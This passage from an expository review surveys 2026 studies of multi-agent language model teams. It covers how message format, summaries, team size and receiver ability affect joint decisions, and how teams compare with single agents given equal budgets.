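- Keep the messages fixed and change the reader, or let it reason for longer. A true limit stays where it is, no matter how good the reader becomes.
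- Lengthen the messages, or write the same content more compactly. If compact writing is enough to fix the problem, the budget was adequate and the format was wasteful.

### Losing, omitting and misreading facts

Chu and Shen made all these comparisons, using small artificial tasks whose ideal answers they could calculate. They asked whether a message format can carry the information needed for the decision (sufficiency), whether the sender picks the relevant facts (selection), and whether the receiver uses them correctly (utilisation).

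A format can be insufficient even if every report is accurate. In the warehouse example, both agents always report a 50 per cent chance that the connectors match, so combining their reports gives the right answer in only two of the four possible cases. In a more detailed version, the product must also meet the order's requirements for capacity and temperature. The probabilities now carry some information, because a demanding order is less likely to have a match. Combining them gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the specifications gave it in all 60. Always answering "incompatible" would do about as well as combining the probabilities, because only 18 of the 64 possible pairings are compatible. The two Qwen models in the test reported the exact probabilities, so the errors came from the format.

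Probabilities can also be all that a team needs. In another task, three agents each read a sensor that is right 70 per cent of the time, and all three see the result of a public inspection that may be right 75 per cent of the time. The sensors' errors are independent. The team can combine n reports by multiplying the odds:

joint odds = (product of the reported odds) / (odds from public evidence)^(n−1).

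If the inspection and all three sensors indicate a fault, each agent reports odds of 7 to 1. The joint odds are 7 × 7 × 7 / 3², or about 38 to 1, a probability of 97 per cent. Dividing by 3² keeps the inspection, which every report includes, from counting three times. With this rule, the reports of both Qwen models yielded the exact answer for all 32 patterns of readings.

Chu and Shen then varied how much information the probabilities lose, by giving two agents one bit each of a code whose parity is a clue. Neither bit is informative alone. For the larger Qwen model, the measured penalty differed from the theoretical loss by at most 0.03 bits in nine settings, so a limit of the message format predicted a real model's errors almost exactly. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) considers even shorter reports, in which agents exchange only the actions they propose. In the connector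 task, an agent whose probability is 50 per cent has no reason to propose one action over the other, so these reports would be useless too.

The test of selection was a lookup task. One agent held a table of 16 or 64 error codes with a yes-or-no entry for each, and another knew which code mattered. With 64 tokens for all messages, the pair answered all 100 cases correctly if the second agent asked first. If the table holder had to send entries without knowing the question, the reader was right in 74. Asking first helped only because the message format was wasteful, although the gap resembles what the theorem for the index problem predicts. A table of 64 entries contains only 64 bits, but the format used about seven tokens per entry, so the table did not fit in the budget. In hexadecimal, where one character stands for four entries, the whole table and the question took at most 33 tokens,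 and the reader got all 50 sampled cases right.

Models also made poor use of the space they had. A simple program fitted seven entries into the budget, and the one that mattered was among them in 29 of 100 cases. When the models chose the entries, the smaller Qwen sent 2.8 on average, and the one that mattered arrived in only 10 cases. The larger Qwen sent 4.9, and the one that mattered arrived in only 19. Asking first can also go wrong, as when Gemma, a small model from Google, left out the question in 32 of 50 exchanges. The answer was correct in all 16 cases in which both the question and the right entry reached the reader.

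With a table of 1,024 entries, the larger Qwen model answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly, even though it received the complete hexadecimal table in about 250 tokens. When Chu and Shen reran the same prompts with the reasoning limit raised from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, it answered all 25 correctly. The messages hadn't changed, so the model had made the three errors in reading the table. Asking first also gave 25 correct answers and delivered only 28 tokens, but it took about eight times as much computation, with model calls using about 42,600 tokens in total, compared with 5,100 for sending the table.

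All three models were small, with at most 27 billion parameters, and Chu and Shen ran compressed versions of them. A stronger model might read the long table without extra reasoning, but it still could not work out the connector type from a report of 50 per cent.

### Silo-Bench

Larger teams have more ways to fail. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divided the input of each task among 2 to 100 agents and let them organise themselves. Depending on the experiment, the agents could send private messages, broadcast to everyone or share files, for up to 100 rounds. The study ran 1,620 experiments, covering 30 algorithmic tasks, six team sizes, three ways of communicating and three open-weight models from 2025.

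The tasks have three levels. In Level I, such as finding the largest number, each agent can report a short result to one collector. In Level II, such as computing running totals, agents mainly need to hear from their neighbours. In Level III, such as sorting, any agent's answer may depend on any other agent's data. DeepSeek-V3.1 did best, with these success rates in per cent:

| | 2 agents | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
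|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level I | 85.0 | 72.0 | 68.7 | 65.7 | 38.1 | 40.6 |
| Level II | 61.7 | 55.3 | 28.3 | 29.5 | 17.4 | 14.3 |
| Level III | 36.2 | 17.2 | 10.0 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Averaged over all tasks and sizes, DeepSeek succeeded 36.9 per cent of the time, GPT-OSS-120B 16.9 per cent and Qwen3-Next 8.2 per cent.

The levels in the table estimate how the number of messages grows with the team. They aren't proved lower bounds on the bits each task requires, so the table doesn't show that tasks with higher communication complexity fail more often. Tasks at Levels I and II both need a number of messages proportional to the number of agents, yet their success rates differ widely. Finding the median is a Level III task, although it doesn't require every agent to write to every other. A coordinator can propose a number, ask each agent how many of its values are smaller, and halve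 the range of candidates each time. For values below a million, that takes about 20 rounds of short replies.

The clearest evidence against message limits as the explanation is a Level I task, the XOR checksum, which is parity applied separately to each binary digit of a list of numbers. Each agent has to report only one number, as it does when the team looks for the maximum. DeepSeek teams found the maximum 93.3 per cent of the time and the checksum 6.1 per cent. A mistake in one number usually leaves the maximum unchanged but always changes the checksum. In the parity experiments of Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, a program decided who sent what to whom. Here the agents also had to agree on a procedure, and in one run with 100 agents they submitted 12 different answers.

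Liu and colleagues examined execution logs to find out why runs failed. In 37.2 per cent of the runs they classified, an agent submitted an answer before hearing from enough others, in one case after contacting only 28 of 100. In 29.9 per cent, the agents submitted different answers, and in 28.6 per cent, an agent had received all the data it needed but calculated wrongly. Many runs had more than one of these problems. The agents usually had plenty of room for more messages, since DeepSeek filled an average of only 7.5 per cent of its context window.

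Liu and colleagues conclude that agents communicate well but can't combine what they learn. They also cite partial scores. On Level I, DeepSeek scored 88.0 per cent on a measure that gives credit for answers close to the right one, but only 62.0 per cent on the strict measure. The logs are better evidence, because the partial score is based only on the answers and not on what the agents had received. But the logs also make the conclusion less clear-cut, because agents who stop too early have failed to collect the information.

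Larger inputs explain part of the decline. The total input grows with the team, and a single GPT-OSS agent that received all of it also did much worse on larger inputs. On Level I, its success rate fell from 96.7 per cent with two agents' data to 20.0 per cent with 100 agents' data. Teams of the same model fell from 82.0 to 10.0 per cent. On Level III with two agents' data, where the input is small, one agent succeeded 80.0 per cent of the time and a team 41.0 per cent. That gap shows the effect of splitting the data better than the decline does. Liu and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so small differences between neighbouring team sizes mean little.

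### Teams that work from real documents

A team may do better on tasks that resemble the text models learn from. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built decisions from contracts, company filings, medical papers and software code. For most decisions, they identified a set of facts that together support the right answer but leave it uncertain if any one is missing. They tested eight models in three conditions: one model received all the facts, each member of a team received one fact, or each member received a longer text containing its fact. In the team conditions, a coordinator questioned one member at a time and made the decision.

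Spreading the facts across a team lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points on average, and hiding them in longer texts lowered it by another 19.9 points. Chu and Shen mention a similar result from another benchmark, HiddenBench, where teams of 15 different models averaged 30.1 per cent and a single agent with all the information averaged 80.7 per cent.

Park and colleagues also varied the message budget. With GPT-5.5 on 53 legal cases, raising the budget from 32 to 128 tokens per message increased the success rate from 55.3 to 78.6 per cent, but raising it to 256 brought no further gain. So 32 tokens, or about 25 words, was too short for these models, but something other than message length caused the failures that remained at 128 tokens, or about 100 words.

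The researchers found some of the other causes by changing one part of the exchange at a time. In 44 tax cases, some team members had received long source texts but held none of the necessary facts. The decision-maker was right 21.2 per cent of the time when it saw everyone's messages, and 68.9 per cent of the time when the researchers deleted those members' messages and left the rest unchanged. The necessary messages had arrived in both conditions, so the lower accuracy came from too much communication. The test doesn't show whether the extra messages misled the decision-maker or only made the useful ones harder to find.

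Questions can also be too narrow. In 59 finance cases, a team whose members spoke in turn did better than one with a coordinator who asked specific questions. Its lead was 17.8 points when each member held one fact and 31.4 when one member held most of them. That member nearly always spoke, but mainly just answered the coordinator's question. After the researchers replaced the questions with a plain invitation to contribute, concentrating the facts in one member no longer caused a significant extra loss. Unlike Bob in the index problem, a coordinator who doesn't know what the others hold can't ask for exactly what is missing.

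Training can improve a team without changing its channel. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model, with a reward that depended only on the final decision. On one set of finance questions, its score rose from 21.9 to 41.1 per cent. The agents also learned to let more members speak, although the reward did not measure this. Poor use of the channel must therefore have caused at least the part of the original shortfall that training removed.

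### When a summary beats the full history

If message limits were the main problem, giving each worker the complete history should always help. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, tested this on tasks that a planner had split into a sequence of steps. In one condition, every step had access to everything that had happened before. In the other, each worker saw only its own step and a relay, which is a short summary from the previous worker. The table gives the team's lead with relays over the version with the full history, in percentage points:

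| | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | +19.4 | +15.7 | +2.3 |
| Collecting facts in a table (WideSearch) | +7.9 | +6.3 | +2.8 |
| Travel plans, common-sense checks | +1.1 | +18.3 | +2.8 |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | +8.0 | +8.6 | −0.3 |
| Office software (WorkBench) | −0.5 | −8.6 | −1.4 |
| Travel plans, constraints on the whole trip | +1.7 | +16.1 | −23.3 |

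In the household tasks, one worker finds an object and another uses it, so the relay has to include little more than the object's location. The office tasks depend on exact names, times and identification numbers from earlier steps, which summaries easily omit. Weaker models gained more from short relays, probably because they handle long histories poorly.

Yu and colleagues express the trade-off as

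gain = H(M | m) − β · Δ.

M is the full history and m is the relay. H(M | m) is the number of bits the relay leaves out, and Δ is the number of those bits that the next worker needed. The factor β is larger for stronger models, which lose more from missing facts and gain less from a shorter text. A relay that leaves out 10,000 bits, 20 of which the next worker needs, helps if β is below 500. But Yu and colleagues didn't measure β, and they judged the length of a sufficient relay from the nature of each task. The formula therefore describes the pattern in the table better than it predicts the result for a new task.

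The loss of 23.3 points on travel plans does not prove that these plans require long messages. The constraints on a whole trip include the total budget, the types of food and the rules of the accommodation. A relay could state the remaining budget and list the other requirements in a few dozen tokens. The relays in the experiment evidently lost information that the strongest model needed, but a better summary might have kept it within the same limit.

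To test whether missing facts cause failures, the researchers removed some from the relay. Removing the object's location and state lowered success on the household tasks by 1.5 points for each of the two weaker models and by 5.2 for the strongest. These losses are surprisingly small, given that the next worker needs those facts. The worker can probably recover much of the missing information by searching the rooms, similar to how Christiano's workers return to the input.

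The comparison in the table also somewhat favours the team, because following a planner's steps with the full history isn't the best way to use a single agent. On the household tasks, an ordinary single agent with Qwen3.5-27B succeeded 90.3 per cent of the time, compared with 89.5 per cent for the team. But with Qwen2.5-7B the team did better, at 54.5 per cent compared with 36.6 per cent.

### Messages that are complete but not usable

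In the two-party model, Bob can decode any message that contains the answer. In *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study receivers without this ability. They prove that a short message can preserve everything relevant to a decision and still leave the receiver wrong almost half the time, even though the same receiver would make no errors with the original, longer text. The proof relies on a receiver that can read some forms of the information but not others, like a person given the right instructions in a language they don't know.

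To see whether real models behave like this, the researchers rewrote messages in a stricter code without changing their content. Accuracy fell by 13.5 points on a customer service benchmark, 6.0 on one about finding relevant code and 3.5 on one about using software tools. It didn't change on a benchmark for simple function calls.

In the main experiments, a model with a broad view of the task could send at most 128 tokens to another model, which had to choose the next step. With Qwen3.5-9B as the receiver, the message raised accuracy on the code benchmark from 63.3 to 77.5 per cent. Giving the receiver the sender's whole context instead lowered it to 29.4 per cent. On the tool benchmark, the same kind of message lowered accuracy from 88.9 to 65.3 per cent, but replacing the sender with a smaller model identical to the receiver raised it to 91.7 per cent. The limit was the same for all these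 messages, so it can't explain why some raised accuracy and others lowered it.

Xie and colleagues then gave identical messages to eight different receivers. Six chose both the right file and the right action about 70 per cent of the time. GLM-5 did so 38.2 per cent of the time and MiniMax-M2.5 only 3.6 per cent. GLM-5 picked the right file as often as the best of the others, but chose the right action in only about half of those cases. The typical error was choosing to read a file when the benchmark's correct answer was to edit it. A careful programmer might do the same, so some of these errors may reflect how the benchmark scores actions. Either way, the difference comes from the receivers, since the messages were the same.

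A team can fail to use a message even when it is short and clear. Naming the most expert member of a team of eight takes only three bits. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams of language models underperformed their expert by 6.3 to 41.1 per cent even when they knew who the expert was. They tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams did so more. MAKER's voting avoids such compromises but works only when members are about equally likely to be right.

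### One agent with the same budget

Teams usually write more than single agents, so they may do well only because they compute more. Tran and Kiela (*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, 2026) gave both the same total budget of thinking tokens, which a model writes while reasoning before it answers. The questions required combining several facts about the world.

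They begin by arguing that the best possible single agent is never worse than a team, because one agent with the whole context can imitate all the members. This argument depends on one agent being able to read the whole context and use it perfectly. It is therefore not a reason against splitting an input that is too long for any one worker, which is the main reason for factored computation.

The experiments used Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and two versions of Gemini 2.5, all from 2025. The table shows their average accuracy in per cent on two sets of questions. In the sequential team, workers solve one step each and pass on their results. In the debate, two agents answer and criticise each other, and a third decides.

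| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 |

The teams led only at the smallest budget, which left hardly any room for reasoning. With 10,000 tokens, debate came within a point of the single agent, while the sequential team stayed about four points behind. The budgets were upper limits, and Tran and Kiela note that they could measure the Gemini models' thinking only approximately.

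These results are weak evidence about message limits. In several of the teams, including the debate, every member saw the whole question, so members didn't need messages to learn any part of the input. The sequential team also made some of its errors after it had found the right answer. Tran and Kiela examined 124 questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly alone but not as a team. In 23 of them, the right answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer. Most answers to such questions are names or dates, which are short enough to fit in almost any message.

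Teams did better when the text was badly damaged. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70 per cent of the tokens with random ones, the sequential team with Qwen3-30B clearly beat the single agent. It also won when they masked 70 per cent, but not when they deleted the same share or added irrelevant sentences. If both systems start from the same damaged text, the team has no extra information, so its lead must come from making better use of what is left.
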